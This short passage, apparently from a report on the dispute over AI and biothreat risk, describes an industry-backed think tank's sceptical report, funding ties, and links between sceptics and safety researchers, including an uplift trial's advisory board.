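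The sceptical case also has wealthy backers. ITIF, a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), which used the change in experts' tone that year to warn against "premature regulation". Two small null results could not support the "about-face" it described, and the companies' own later trials found large gains in planning.

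The two camps have more contact than a dispute about funding would suggest. Luca Righetti hosted an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and later consulted her for his GovAI report on bioterrorism. Active Site's trial is the largest public test of the question the camps disagree about, and its advisory board included Vogel, a sceptic, alongside representatives of Sentinel Bio, a safety donor, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
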